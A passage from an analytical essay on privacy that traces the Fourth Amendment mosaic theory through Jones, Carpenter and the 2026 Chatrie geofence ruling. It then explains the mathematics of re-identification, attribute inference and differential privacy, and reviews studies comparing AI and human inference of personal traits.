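In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals court overturned Jones's conviction. Judge Douglas Ginsburg agreed that a stranger might have seen any one of Jones's trips. But the chance that the same stranger would see all of them for a month was "essentially nil", so Jones had never exposed the whole pattern to the public. Ginsburg also wrote that the difference between one journey and a month of journeys was "not one of degree but of kind", because the police could learn things from the pattern that they could not learn from any single trip. One visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, for example, but it reveals more if she visits a baby supply shop a few weeks later.

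Judge David Sentelle disagreed. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, he wrote that a driver's reasonable expectation of privacy on the highway is zero, and that "[t]he sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero." This relies on the additivity premise, which fails for the same reason as with the thousand barrels of waste in the lake. Sentelle's sum would be correct if the police learned a fixed amount from each trip and nothing from the combination. But the conclusion that the woman is pregnant comes from her visits to the gynaecologist and the baby shop together.

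When the case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine justices agreed that there had been a search. The majority relied on the fact that the police had trespassed by attaching a device to the car, so it did not have to decide whether a month of tracking was itself a search. But five justices suggested in separate opinions that it was. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, argued that society had never expected the police to record a car's every movement for weeks, because doing so used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". He did not say when the tracking became a search, only that it had certainly done so before the end of the fourth week. Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked whether people expect the government to be able to learn about their politics, religion and sex lives "more or less at will". She added that even brief tracking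 could reveal a trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a motel that rents rooms by the hour.

Alito's reasoning makes the cost of surveillance constitutionally relevant. Following someone for a month once required shifts of officers in several cars, so police chiefs saved it for serious cases, and nobody needed a rule against following everyone. GPS removed the expense that had limited surveillance. Alito suggested that the same tracking might not be a search if the crime were "extraordinary", since the police might have paid for traditional surveillance in such a case.

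### Kerr's objections to the mosaic

Kerr, who named the Fourth Amendment version of the mosaic theory, wants courts to reject it. He objects first that its supporters disagree about what to measure. Ginsburg asked what a stranger would see, Alito asked what people expect the police to do, and Sotomayor asked how much power the government gains. Alito's question is hard to answer because most people know little about police investigations.

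His more damaging questions are about counting. Suppose the courts decide that seven days of tracking is a search.

- If a tracker switches itself on for one hour a day over 28 days, have the police followed the car for 28 days or for 28 hours?
- If they stop after five days and track the same man for three more days some years later, does that make eight?
- If they use GPS for six days, phone records for three and their own eyes for one, is the total ten days or six?
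- If state officers track him for five days and federal officers then do the same, has anybody searched?

Even when the police have clearly crossed the line, a court must decide which evidence to exclude. If they tracked a man for ten days and the tracking became a search after seven, the court could exclude all ten days of evidence or only the last three. Warrants pose another problem, because a warrant must describe the particular place to be searched and a mosaic covers wherever the suspect goes. Kerr also expects the police to have moved on to new technology by the time judges answer these questions for the old one.

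Some scholars reply that judges deal with vague standards all the time. Kerr quotes one group who said that answering such puzzles "is why we have judges", and complains that they offered no answers themselves. Christopher Slobogin proposed some in a model statute, with limits such as 20 minutes and 48 hours, but Kerr notes that a proposed statute leaves open how the mosaic theory would work as constitutional law. *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) describes an attempt to find the threshold by computer, which Kerr also criticized. A commentator at the Cato Institute found Kerr's objections forceful but thought courts would need some kind of mosaic theory anyway, because technology was making easy what had once been too laborious.

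Police officers have to know whether to apply for a warrant, so a vague boundary is a practical problem for them in a way that it isn't for philosophers discussing when grains of sand become a heap.

Kerr does not object to the theory's purpose. He argues that courts have long practised what he calls equilibrium-adjustment, in which judges loosen the rules on searches when new technology makes it much easier for criminals to hide, and tighten them when it makes the police much more powerful. He compares this to a driver who accelerates uphill and eases off downhill to keep a steady speed. In his view, a court that wants to tighten the rules should hold that a technique is always a search, as the Supreme Court did with the listening device in *Katz*, rather than that it becomes one after an unknown number of days.

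Equilibrium-adjustment conflicts with the efficiency claim because it treats a large enough fall in the cost of surveillance as a reason to change the law. But it is a theory about restoring an earlier balance of power, and does not by itself explain why that balance was right. A defender of the efficiency claim could say that the police of 1980 caught too few robbers and that judges should welcome the improvement.

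### Seven days of phone records

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made part of the mosaic theory law. Mobile networks keep a time-stamped record whenever a phone connects to a nearby antenna. Officers who suspected Timothy Carpenter of robbing Radio Shack stores ordered a phone company, without a warrant, to hand over seven days of his records, which showed that his phone had been near the robberies. The Court held that obtaining the records was a search, because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements".

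Phone records let the police trace a person's movements from before he became a suspect, which they cannot do by starting to follow him now. The nearest human equivalent would be to follow everyone constantly in case one of them later became a suspect, and the phone companies had in effect already done this. Their records cover even people whom nobody suspects, and the police can consult them at "the click of a button".

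The Court also refused to extend the third-party doctrine to these records. It reasoned that the records reveal far more than dialled numbers or cheques, and that people do not really choose to share them, because they can hardly live in modern society without a phone. But the Court limited its holding to seven days or more and left shorter periods for another case. *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (Tokson, 2020) discusses how lower courts then divided, some accepting the mosaic theory and others rejecting it.

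### Two hours in *Chatrie*

On 20 May 2019, a man with a gun robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and cameras showed that he had walked over from a neighbouring church and seemed to be talking on a mobile phone, but the police could not identify him. So they obtained a geofence warrant, which police were using more and more often. With this kind of warrant, police ask a company which phones were near a crime when it happened, rather than starting with a suspect or a place to search, as they would with an ordinary warrant.

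The company was Google, which ran a service called Location History. Once a user turned it on, it logged their phone's position about every two minutes, even when no Google app was open. More than 500 million people had turned it on. The service combined signals from satellites, cell towers and Wi-Fi networks to locate a phone to within about 20 metres, and it could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on.

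The search had three stages. Google first gave the police anonymous data on the 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union within half an hour of the robbery, before or after. The police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including places outside that radius. Finally, the police chose three and received their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and moved towards a residential area immediately afterwards.

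The case divided the lower courts. The trial judge thought the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment, but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on it in good faith. Two of the three appeals judges who heard the case next held that there had been no search. When the full appeals court reheard it, the judges split seven to seven on that question.

The Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that obtaining the Location History data was a search. Most of her argument builds on *Carpenter*. Location History was more precise than the records in that case, the police could use it to look into the past just as easily, and users were more likely to think of it as their own. Kagan compared it to a personal journal because people consulted it to remember a restaurant or the sights they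 saw on holiday.

| Case | What the police used | Period | Precision | Readings | A search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Knotts* (1983) | Radio beeper, with officers following | One journey | Officers had to stay near | Not recorded | No |
| *Jones* (2012) | GPS tracker on a car | 28 days | 50 to 100 feet | Every 7 seconds in motion | Yes, because of the trespass |
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Phone company's records | 7 days | ⅛ to 4 square miles | About 101 a day | Yes |
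| *Chatrie* (2026) | Google Location History | 2 hours | About 20 metres | About 720 a day | Yes |

At these rates, seven days of Carpenter's records would contain about 700 readings, while two hours of Location History would contain about 60. The Court therefore protected much less data than before, although each reading was more precise. A circle with a 20-metre radius covers less than 1/200 of the smallest area in which the phone company could place Carpenter.

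The government argued that two hours was too short to reveal much about anyone's life, and that a single stop at a doctor's office does not show why the person went. Kagan answered that people want to keep single trips private too, and that the police could use a geofence to see who had been at a particular clinic or political rally. More fundamentally, she refused to make protection begin only once an intrusion "goes too far". An officer who opens a front door by an inch and sees only a rug has still searched the house, and the agents in *Katz* conducted a search even though they recorded only 18 minutes of calls.

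Her most original argument is that the police looked at two hours of data but could choose those hours from everything in Google's database. She wrote that "that concern" arises because the government "can access all of a cell-phone user's movements". She considered the ability to pick the most useful hours afterwards more of a benefit to the police than a limit on them.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but rejected this reasoning. He raised the efficiency claim by asking why tracking Chatrie digitally for an hour or two should invade his privacy when an officer could have tailed him for the same time without a warrant. Gorsuch avoided that question by treating Location History as Chatrie's property, since Chatrie could edit it, delete it and keep others out, much as he could with a paper diary.

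The majority has an answer to Gorsuch. An officer who tails a man for two hours must pick the man and the hours in advance, and he learns only what happens after he starts. In Midlothian the police picked the place and the hours almost a month after the robbery, then found the men in the database. No amount of money would have let an officer do that unless other officers had been following everybody since before the crime. This supports the view that the difference comes from scale, because a person could have made each observation, but only the completeness of the collection made the search possible.

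The ruling did not settle whether the warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have held it invalid because the officers decided for themselves whose data to examine more closely. They first asked for more information about all 19 people and narrowed the list to nine only because Google insisted. Three of those nine had travelled to or from homes, a school or a hospital. In a different case in 2024, three judges of another federal appeals court had concluded that geofence warrants were always unconstitutional, as Brookings reports.

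### Alito's dissent

Alito had argued in *Jones* that a month of tracking was a search, but he thought two hours was not. He wrote that *Carpenter* protected a record of a person's whole life, whereas this record was short and centred on a credit union, a place open to the public. He thought a court could exclude any part that showed what someone did in a private place and keep the rest.

He also thought that Chatrie had shared the data by choice, since a phone works without Location History and only about a third of Google's account holders had turned it on. Kagan replied that Google had repeatedly asked users to turn it on, often warning that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise, and had not told them in the prompt how often it would record their location. She added that almost everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email, requires them to agree to something.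 In Dorf on Law's *A Few Somewhat Random Reactions to the Court’s Latest Term, Part One* (2026), Neil Buchanan welcomes this reasoning but worries that the remark about what the prompt left out could let companies add the missing details and claim that their users have consented.

Alito is more persuasive when he asks where the new line falls. Under *Miller*, the police can still get bank records without a warrant, yet card payments can show which doctors a person visits and which causes he supports, and it is nearly as hard to live without a bank card as without a phone. Alito asked whether the police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or payments through Venmo, an app for sending money, but the majority did not say. The question matters a great deal for prediction because retailers identified pregnant customers from their purchases, not their movements. In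 TeachPrivacy's *Is the Fourth Amendment Third Party Doctrine Dead?*, Solove asks whether anything is left of the third-party doctrine, which would settle such cases in the government's favour.

Alito also complained that the decision would make no practical difference. Chatrie would probably lose anyway because the officers had acted in good faith. And in July 2025 Google had moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, so it could no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. A company can thus restore some practical obscurity by redesigning its product, but this change protects only the data from one Google service. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out that many other apps still collect location data. It gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company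 may keep that data.

### Quantity or capacity

The law firm Stevens & Lee suggests in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* that the decision may end the mosaic theory in practice. If two hours of location data is enough for a search, courts no longer need to decide whether two days is. This seems right for phone location data held by companies. Kagan raised puzzles like Kerr's against the government, asking how often a six-hour limit would reset and whether state and federal officers would each get their own six hours. Like Kerr, she solved them by calling the technique a search every time.

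Her reason, however, still comes from the mosaic theory. Two hours of data needs protection partly because of all the other hours the police could have looked at. The justices had considered how much the police collected about a suspect in *Jones* and *Carpenter*, and in *Chatrie* they also considered how much the police could collect about anyone.

A test of capacity is easier for the police to follow, since they know before they start whether they're asking for data from an enormous database. It also resembles the argument that anyone with unchecked power over people dominates them, even without using it. But the Court said in *Karo* that the mere potential to invade someone's privacy is not a search, and in *Chatrie* the police had actually obtained the data.

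Capacity can't be the whole test either. A large bank's records cover its customers' spending as completely as Location History covered its users' movements, but *Miller* still lets the police get bank records without a warrant. Kagan also relied on how revealing location is, on Location History's resemblance to a journal and on users' lack of a real choice. Future courts could limit *Chatrie* by stressing any of these. Gorsuch agreed only with the result, so only five justices accepted her reasoning.

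The mosaic theory probably also survives where the police collect the observations themselves. If they point a camera at a man's front gate for three months, they aren't drawing on an existing database, and a passer-by could have made any one of the camera's observations. *Knotts* still permits a single observation of that kind. To call the three months a search, a court will have to add the observations together, and it will again face Kerr's questions about counting.

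### Collecting facts and drawing conclusions

The justices agree more about scale than their votes suggest. Alito dissented in both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, but in his *Jones* opinion he treated four weeks of tracking as different from tracking a short trip. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also dissented in *Chatrie*, but wrote that she had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter*. Judges have repeatedly rejected the efficiency claim for location tracking, even after hearing it from capable government lawyers. This is good evidence that scale can matter morally and legally, but the cases did not measure how tracking affects people, and Kagan's warning of a "virtual panopticon" was a judgement about power rather than a finding about behaviour.

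These decisions are also about collecting information, which is only one part of prediction. Kerr divides surveillance into acquiring, analysing and using information, and notes that Fourth Amendment law has traditionally dealt only with acquiring it. Once the police lawfully have a set of facts, they may usually draw any conclusion from them. Alito and Sotomayor hinted at something broader in their *Jones* opinions when they wrote of police who "catalogue" or "aggregate" movements. Kerr asked whether a mosaic would exist if the police gathered a great deal of data and never combined it. *Chatrie* leaves his question open, because the search there occurred when the police obtained the data, regardless of what they later inferred from it.

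The Court came closest to the question of inference in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents pointed a heat sensor at a man's house and concluded that he was growing marijuana under lamps. The dissenters thought the agents had only drawn an inference from heat that had already left the house. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that measuring the heat was the search. So the police cannot excuse a search by saying they still had to interpret the results, but interpretation is not itself a search. If Tim, the data scientist who worked out his neighbour's politics from a pickup truck, had been a police officer, the Fourth Amendment would probably not have prevented this.

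The Fourth Amendment also does not restrict a private company that makes predictions for its own purposes, because it applies only to the government and those acting for it. *Chatrie* concerned data that the police had forced a company to hand over, and did not decide whether police may buy similar data instead. Any limits on what companies infer have to come mainly from legislation.

Rules about how police collect data can also miss the harm caused by a wrong prediction. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of Kerr's 2025 book on digital searches, begins with Randal Reid, whom police arrested on a Georgia highway, accused of stealing purses in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. Facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a man in surveillance footage. A limit on how many days the police may follow someone would not have helped Reid, because they had not followed him.

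## The mathematics of combining harmless facts

Two facts can each reveal nothing about a secret and together reveal all of it, so Judge Sentelle's sum-of-zeros argument fails. Such pairs are rare, though, and most harmless facts reveal a little on their own. A few of them may be enough to identify the person behind a record, and a few dozen to guess what that person has kept private.

### Singling out one person

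A fact true of half the population carries one bit of information, because it halves the number of people who fit. A fact true of a fraction p of people carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a job held by one person in 1,024 carries ten bits. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, 33 bits are enough to single out one person among the eight billion alive. Bits add up only if the facts are independent. Someone who already knows that a person is pregnant gains almost nothing by learning that she is a woman.

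In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used census data to estimate that a five-digit postcode, sex and full date of birth were enough to single out 87% of the US population. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 and got about 63%. The percentage depends heavily on how many people live in each postcode. If birth dates fall evenly over 80 years, there are 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex, and the chance that nobody else in a postcode of n people shares a given resident's combination is about e^(−n/58,400). That chance is 87% in a postcode of 8,000 people and 60% in one of 30,000.

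Sweeney had already used these three facts to identify one man's hospital records. Massachusetts had released the records of state employees, including the governor, William Weld, without their names. Weld lived in Cambridge, and Sweeney bought the city's voter list for $20. Six voters had his birth date, three of the six were men, and only one of those lived in his postcode, so she could tell which hospital records were his. This took no superhuman skill, and a clerk with the same two lists and enough time could have done it by hand. The lists were a threat because both covered so many people.

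Combining more facts makes almost everyone unique. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* (2025) cites an estimate that 15 attributes would identify 99.98% of Americans. It also warns that being in a large dataset doesn't protect people who belong to a small population. Volunteers in a brain tumour study, for example, are easier to identify because few people have brain tumours. Knowing that someone has a condition that affects one person in 10,000 provides about 13 of the 33 bits needed to identify them.

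Someone can be unique in a dataset without being identified. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) explains that a person outside the sample may share the facts that make someone unique within it, and that an attacker who doesn't know those facts can't use them. But if the attacker knows them, and knows that the person is in the sample, the match is certain. If several people fit, the chance of picking the right one is one divided by the size of the group, according to the *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023). An attacker who is one bit short of singling someone out therefore has a 50% chance, and one who is two bits short has a 25% chance.

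Movements identify people even faster than birth dates do. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and three colleagues examined 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. Four points, each an hour and the nearest antenna, were enough to single out 95% of them. *When Enough Is Enough* (Bellovin, Hutchins and colleagues, 2014) explains this with three people who walk from Union Square in New York to Washington Square. Those two points fit all three, but if one then goes to the East Village, one to the West Village and one to Little Italy, a third point separates them. Some points carry more bits than others. De Montjoye's team contrasted the campus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) at 3 a.m., where few people could have been, with downtown Boston on a Friday evening.

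### Adding up weak clues

One defence against re-identification is k-anonymity, which means blurring a table until each person in it matches at least k − 1 others. *Practical and Ready-to-Use Methodology to Assess the re-identification Risk in Anonymized Datasets* (2025) shows how this can fail through attribute inference. If a table has three people in their twenties and all three have colds, anyone who knows that a particular man in his twenties is in the table learns that he has a cold, without learning which row is his.

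Most attribute inference is less certain than this and relies on clues that only shift the probability. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × P(clue | trait) / P(clue | no trait).

The fraction at the end, the likelihood ratio, is how many times as common the clue is among people with the trait as among people without it.

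Suppose an illness affects 2% of people, so the odds that a given customer has it are 1 to 49. A shop knows twenty things about her, such as when she shops and which brand of tea she buys, and each is 1.3 times as common among people with the illness as among people without it. One clue raises the probability from 2% to only 2.6%, too small a change to act on. But if the clues are independent, all twenty together multiply the odds by 1.3²⁰, or about 190. The odds become 190 to 49, which is a probability of about 80%.

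Clues are seldom independent. A man who buys running shoes, running socks and a running watch has given the shop something closer to one clue than three. If the twenty clues overlap so much that they carry only as much information as eight independent ones, they multiply the odds by 1.3⁸, or about 8.2, and the probability is just 14%.

Very little overlap is enough to do this. In a standard model, each clue is a measurement that follows a bell curve, and every pair of clues has the same correlation r, among people with the illness and among people without it. Then n clues are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. The right-hand column uses r = 0.08, a correlation so weak that most researchers would ignore it.

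| Number of clues | Probability if independent | Probability if correlated at 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 7% | 5% |
| 10 | 22% | 9% |
| 15 | 51% | 12% |
| 20 | 80% | 14% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 21% |

As the number of correlated clues grows, their combined predictive value approaches that of 1/r independent clues, or 12.5 in this case, and the probability never rises above about 35%. A company with ten thousand such clues would still have to conclude that the customer is probably healthy, and it would need a different kind of information to do better.

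A person can multiply twenty ratios by hand, but discovering the ratios for weak clues requires many records. Suppose a clue appears in 13% of people with an illness and 10% of people without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, a researcher needs records of about 50,000 people, of whom 1,000 have the illness. A family doctor with 2,000 patients would have about 40 with the illness, and would have to notice that five of them showed the clue rather than the four expected if it were unrelated to the illness. Nobody could learn a clue this weak from experience alone. But actuaries and epidemiologists were compiling such ratios long before machine learning, so the use of weak clues does not by itself establish a difference in capability between AI and humans.

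### Facts that reveal nothing separately

In the illness example, each clue was informative by itself, but two facts can also be completely uninformative until someone combines them. Suppose a clinic flips a coin for every patient it tests. One file lists how each coin landed. A second file lists "match" if the coin was heads and the test positive, or if the coin was tails and the test negative, and "no match" otherwise.

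| Coin | Second file | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Match | Positive |
| Heads | No match | Negative |
| Tails | Match | Negative |
| Tails | No match | Positive |

The coin reveals nothing about the patient. Neither does the second file, because it shows "match" for half the sick patients (those whose coins were heads) and half the healthy ones (those whose coins were tails). Each file alone has a likelihood ratio of 1, yet anyone who has both can work out every result. The test is positive when exactly one of "heads" and "no match" is true, which logicians call exclusive-or. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the clues are independent, so multiplying these two (1 × 1 = 1) gives the wrong answer.

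An official who checks the two files one at a time before release will correctly find each harmless, but will reveal every patient's result by approving both.

Perfect cases like this seldom occur unless someone designs them, as in ciphers, but milder ones are common. A husband's bill for a Tuesday dinner for two is harmless on its own, and so is a rota that puts his wife on the night shift that evening, but someone who sees both may wonder who he ate with. Humans are good at making such connections. A former police officer told Bellovin and colleagues that a midday visit to an address on a Monday "is a tell" in the drug trade, and that if a Thursday visit regularly follows it, the address is used for pick-ups and drop-offs.

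The officer knew which two days to compare. Someone who does not know must search through combinations of facts, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of facts. A file of 1,000 facts contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. A computer can check them all and may find a combination that no detective would have thought to try. But if one innocent pair in a thousand looks suspicious by chance, checking the pairs will also produce about 500 false leads.

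### Learning about people from other people's data

The likelihood ratios in the illness example have to come from people whose health the shop knows, but the customer doesn't have to be one of them. Retailers similarly learned the signs of pregnancy from other shoppers.

Her refusal to disclose makes almost no difference to the calculation. Suppose a million people with the illness share their records, and 13% of them buy a certain tea. The typical sampling error in that percentage is about 0.03 percentage points. If nine in ten withdraw, the error rises to about 0.11 points, still far smaller than the gap between 13% and 10% that makes the tea a clue. One person's withdrawal would have no detectable effect. Individual consent therefore cannot prevent this kind of inference, and the moral idea of predictive privacy rests on that mathematical fact.

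She could try to hide her purchases as well as her diagnosis, but other people may give those clues away. In *Incremental Learning with Accuracy Prediction of Social and Individual Properties*, Altshuler, Aharony and colleagues (2011) collected phone data from 140 adults in a community for young families beside MIT. To guess people's ethnicity, they mapped who texted whom and used an algorithm to divide the map into 13 groups. They assigned everyone in a group the ethnicity of the majority of its members whose ethnicity they knew. This was right for 77 of 128 people, or 60%. A participant who hadn't disclosed her ethnicity would still have received a label, because others in her group had disclosed theirs.

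A score of 60% may not be impressive, since always guessing the community's largest ethnic group could also be right fairly often. The same researchers did far better than chance at guessing participants' partners by picking the person whose phone was near the participant's for the longest time. They were right for 44 of 67 couples, though any neighbour could have named nearly all of them.

Inference from other people's data is limited because people who disclose an illness may differ from people who hide it, so a pattern that holds for the first group may not hold for the second. Bellovin and colleagues make a similar point about location, where a program trained on delivery drivers would be poor at predicting the movements of a stay-at-home mother. But staying silent does little to protect someone who resembles many of the people who disclose. Neighbours also judge people by their friends,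 but a woman who confides in nobody can still keep a good deal from them, whereas to keep as much from the shop she would need thousands of strangers to stay silent too.

### Differential privacy

The limit that differential privacy places on the influence of one person's record has an exact definition, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006. A procedure adds random noise to its answers. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and let S be any set of possible answers. The procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

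P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss. If ε is zero, the person's record has no effect on the answer, and the answer is useless. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is at most e^ε. Even if someone already knew everybody else's record, seeing the answer could not change their odds about the remaining person's record by more than that factor.

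Survey researchers used a method that satisfies this definition decades before anyone wrote it down. An interviewer who wants to know how many people have cheated on their taxes asks each person to flip a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A cheat then answers "yes" three times in four and an honest person one time in four, so a "yes" multiplies the odds that the person cheated by 3, and ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If 2% of people cheat, a "yes" raises the probability that the person cheated to only about 6%. The interviewer can still estimate the number of cheats because the randomness from the coins averages out over a large group.

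Now suppose the interviewer asks the same person k times, with fresh coin flips each time. The probabilities of separate answers multiply, so the ratio can be as high as 3ᵏ. In general, k answers with a privacy loss of ε each can multiply the odds by up to (e^ε)ᵏ = e^(kε). The total privacy loss is therefore at most kε, a result known as basic composition. With ε = ln 1.3, or about 0.26, one answer can multiply the odds by 1.3 and twenty can multiply them by 190, as the shop's twenty clues did.

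This is a formal counterpart of the mosaic theory. A data release that would be acceptable on its own may be unacceptable after nineteen others, so the data holder has to keep a running total of the privacy loss and stop when it reaches a limit. The total is a worst case, since random answers rarely all support the same conclusion. More advanced theorems show that over many small releases, the loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of releases, with a small chance that it is greater.

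Basic composition assumes fresh randomness for each answer. The clinic with the two files used the same coin in both, so two releases that each had no privacy loss on their own could together result in complete exposure.

None of this protects the customer whose illness the shop infers from strangers' purchases, because the model was not trained on her record.

### The search for a threshold

Kerr had asked how many days of tracking make a mosaic, and Bellovin and colleagues tried to answer him with machine learning. They propose that researchers train a program on location data from people similar to the suspect, then measure how accurately it answers a sensitive question after one day of tracking, two days, and so on. They say a mosaic exists where the curve of accuracy over time bends sharply upward, because from that point the police learn more from each extra hour than from earlier ones.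 They consider that a mosaic violates privacy if the information is of a protected kind and the program's answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

Nobody had run this experiment when they wrote, and they doubted whether anyone could, given how many questions the police might ask. They illustrate it with a graph they call "utterly made up", on which a mosaic forms after about 108 hours. Even on this graph, the choice of point is open to question, because their measure of how sharply the curve bends is rising fastest at about 108 hours but is still rising at 120 hours, where their figures end.

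For real evidence, they cite Altshuler and colleagues, whose graphs include some apparent jumps. Accuracy in guessing ethnicity rises suddenly after about five weeks of data and again after about 27. But those guesses came from text messages, not location, and the method itself could produce jumps. When the majority in a group changed, the program would relabel the whole group at once. With 13 groups averaging about ten participants, one such change could move the score by nearly eight percentage points.

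Altshuler and colleagues fitted their results with a smooth curve, the Gompertz function, rather than treating the jumps as thresholds. The function is f = ae^(be^(ct)), where t is time, a is the highest accuracy the method can reach, and b and c are negative numbers. The curve bends upward only while −be^(ct) is greater than 1. In three of their four published curves (birthplace, student status and partner), b lies between −0.35 and −0.78, so the curve never bends upward, and learning is fastest on the first day and slows from then on. The curve for ethnicity does bend upward, but the bend is sharpest at the start and disappears by about week 16, with no special change at week 5 or week 27.

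Bellovin and colleagues also suggest a limit of about one week, for a different reason. People's movements repeat weekly, so a person's location today is a good predictor of their location exactly seven days later. *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment*, which Bellovin wrote in reply to Kerr, calls this a "tentative line" and "not firm". Bellovin's 2015 slides, also titled *When Enough is Enough*, state more firmly that "one week is the limit", though they end by calling the matter a legal question rather than a technical one. A weekly routine is a reason to expect the learning curve to flatten after seven days, not bend upward, because the second week mostly repeats the first. Predicting where a person will be also does not establish why they go there.

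Kerr replied with a post that beSpacific's *Enough is Enough* lists as "No, machine learning doesn't resolve how the mosaic theory applies". According to The Living Library's *How Long Is Too Long?*, he objected that the one-week line does not fit earlier versions of the mosaic theory. He has a point. Ginsburg asked what a stranger was likely to see, and Bellovin and colleagues concede that this question needs no machine learning. Alito asked what people expect of the police, but a program's accuracy measures what the police could work out. That might surprise people after two days of tracking, or fail to surprise them after two months. The line would also move whenever programs improved, so an officer could need a warrant this year for tracking that needed none last year.

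In the illness example, the position of such a line depends heavily on choices that have nothing to do with privacy. With independent clues, the probability curve bends upward most sharply at about ten clues, when the probability is about 21%, but it does not pass 50% until the fifteenth. If the illness affected half the population instead of 2%, the first clue would take the probability past 50%, and the curve would never bend upward. Plotting the logarithm of the odds instead of the probability would give a straight line in both cases.

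Research on re-identification also finds smooth curves. *Re-pseudonymization Strategies for Smart Meter Data Are Not Robust* (2024) describes a program that recognises households by their electricity use after the data holder has changed their pseudonyms. Its chance of picking the right household falls steadily as the number of candidates grows from 2 to 67,309. *Re-identification of Individuals in Genomic Datasets Using Public Face Images* (2021) finds that matching DNA to photographs works less well in larger populations, and judges the risk outside the laboratory to be fairly low. But a large population doesn't always hide people well. *On the Robustness of Topics API to a Re-Identification Attack* (2023) simulates a Google system that lets websites see some of a browser user's interests. The chance that a user shares a profile with somebody else rises only with the logarithm of the population,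 and among 100,000 simulated users, 35% to 42% still had a unique profile.

Sudden jumps do happen to individuals. The third point in New York narrowed three walkers to one, and the clinic's second file turned complete ignorance into certainty. But the jump comes at a different moment for each person, and the police can't know in advance when it will come for a particular suspect. Across a population, the jumps average out to a smooth curve. A legislature can still pick a number of days or a value of ε, just as it picks a speed limit even though danger rises smoothly with speed. It has to decide how much exposure is too much before it can use the mathematics to set the limit.

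## Tests of AI against human investigators at uncovering personal facts

### From Facebook Likes to Reddit comments

In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel predicted personal traits of 58,466 Facebook users in the United States from the pages each had "liked", about 170 per person. Given one gay man and one straight man, their program picked the gay man 88% of the time. It did about as well at telling Democrats from Republicans (85%), but was much worse at telling whose parents had separated before the user turned 21 (60%). Few of the useful clues were obvious. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had connected with explicitly gay groups, and a Like for curly fries was one of the best signs of high intelligence.

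Telling which of two men is gay is much easier than finding the gay men in a crowd. Suppose 4% of men are gay and the program's scores follow bell curves of equal width for gay and straight men. A threshold that catches half of the gay men would also flag about 5% of the straight men, and seven in ten of the men it flagged would be straight.

Kosinski's team did not ask people to make the same predictions, but in 2015 Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared a program with humans at judging personality. More than 86,000 volunteers filled in a 100-question personality test, and some of their Facebook friends filled in a ten-question version about them. The program's judgements, based on Likes, correlated with the volunteers' own answers at 0.56, and the friends' judgements at 0.49. The program needed about 10 Likes to do better than a colleague, 70 for a friend, 150 for a relative and 300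 for a spouse. The average volunteer had 227 Likes.

The program was only slightly more accurate than friends, although press reports said that Facebook knew people better than their families did. Converted to probabilities, the correlations imply that the program would correctly place someone above or below average on a trait about 69% of the time, and a friend about 66% of the time. The friends relied on their memories of the person, while the program had the person's Likes and had learned from thousands of other people's tests how Likes relate to traits. Later results were mostly weaker. When Danny Azucar and two colleagues pooled the research on personality and social media in 2018, they found average correlations between 0.29 and 0.40. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal that year, Facebook restricted other companies' access to its users' data, which made Likes harder for outsiders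 to collect.

A detective reading a suspect's Likes would probably not see a Like for curly fries as a sign of intelligence. AI may therefore be able to infer things from Likes that people can't, but nobody has shown this, because the researchers did not give good human judges the same Likes and plenty of time.

Language models work with clues that people find easier to recognise. In 2023 Robin Staab and three colleagues at ETH Zurich gave several models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for facts such as each user's location, income and occupation. The best model's first answer was right about 85% of the time. The researchers estimated that it cost a hundredth as much as a human and worked 240 times as fast. But the answers they counted as right came from people who had read the same comments, so the test could show that a model matched those readers but not that it inferred more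 than they did.

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from this research. Someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work and about the price of "34d", and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A model infers that the writer is a woman of 45 to 50 who lives in Melbourne. A hook turn is a right turn from the left-hand lane, which drivers make at some junctions in Melbourne, 34D is a bra size, and *Twin Peaks* was on television in the early 1990s. Few people would notice all three clues on their own, but a small team with an encyclopaedia could.

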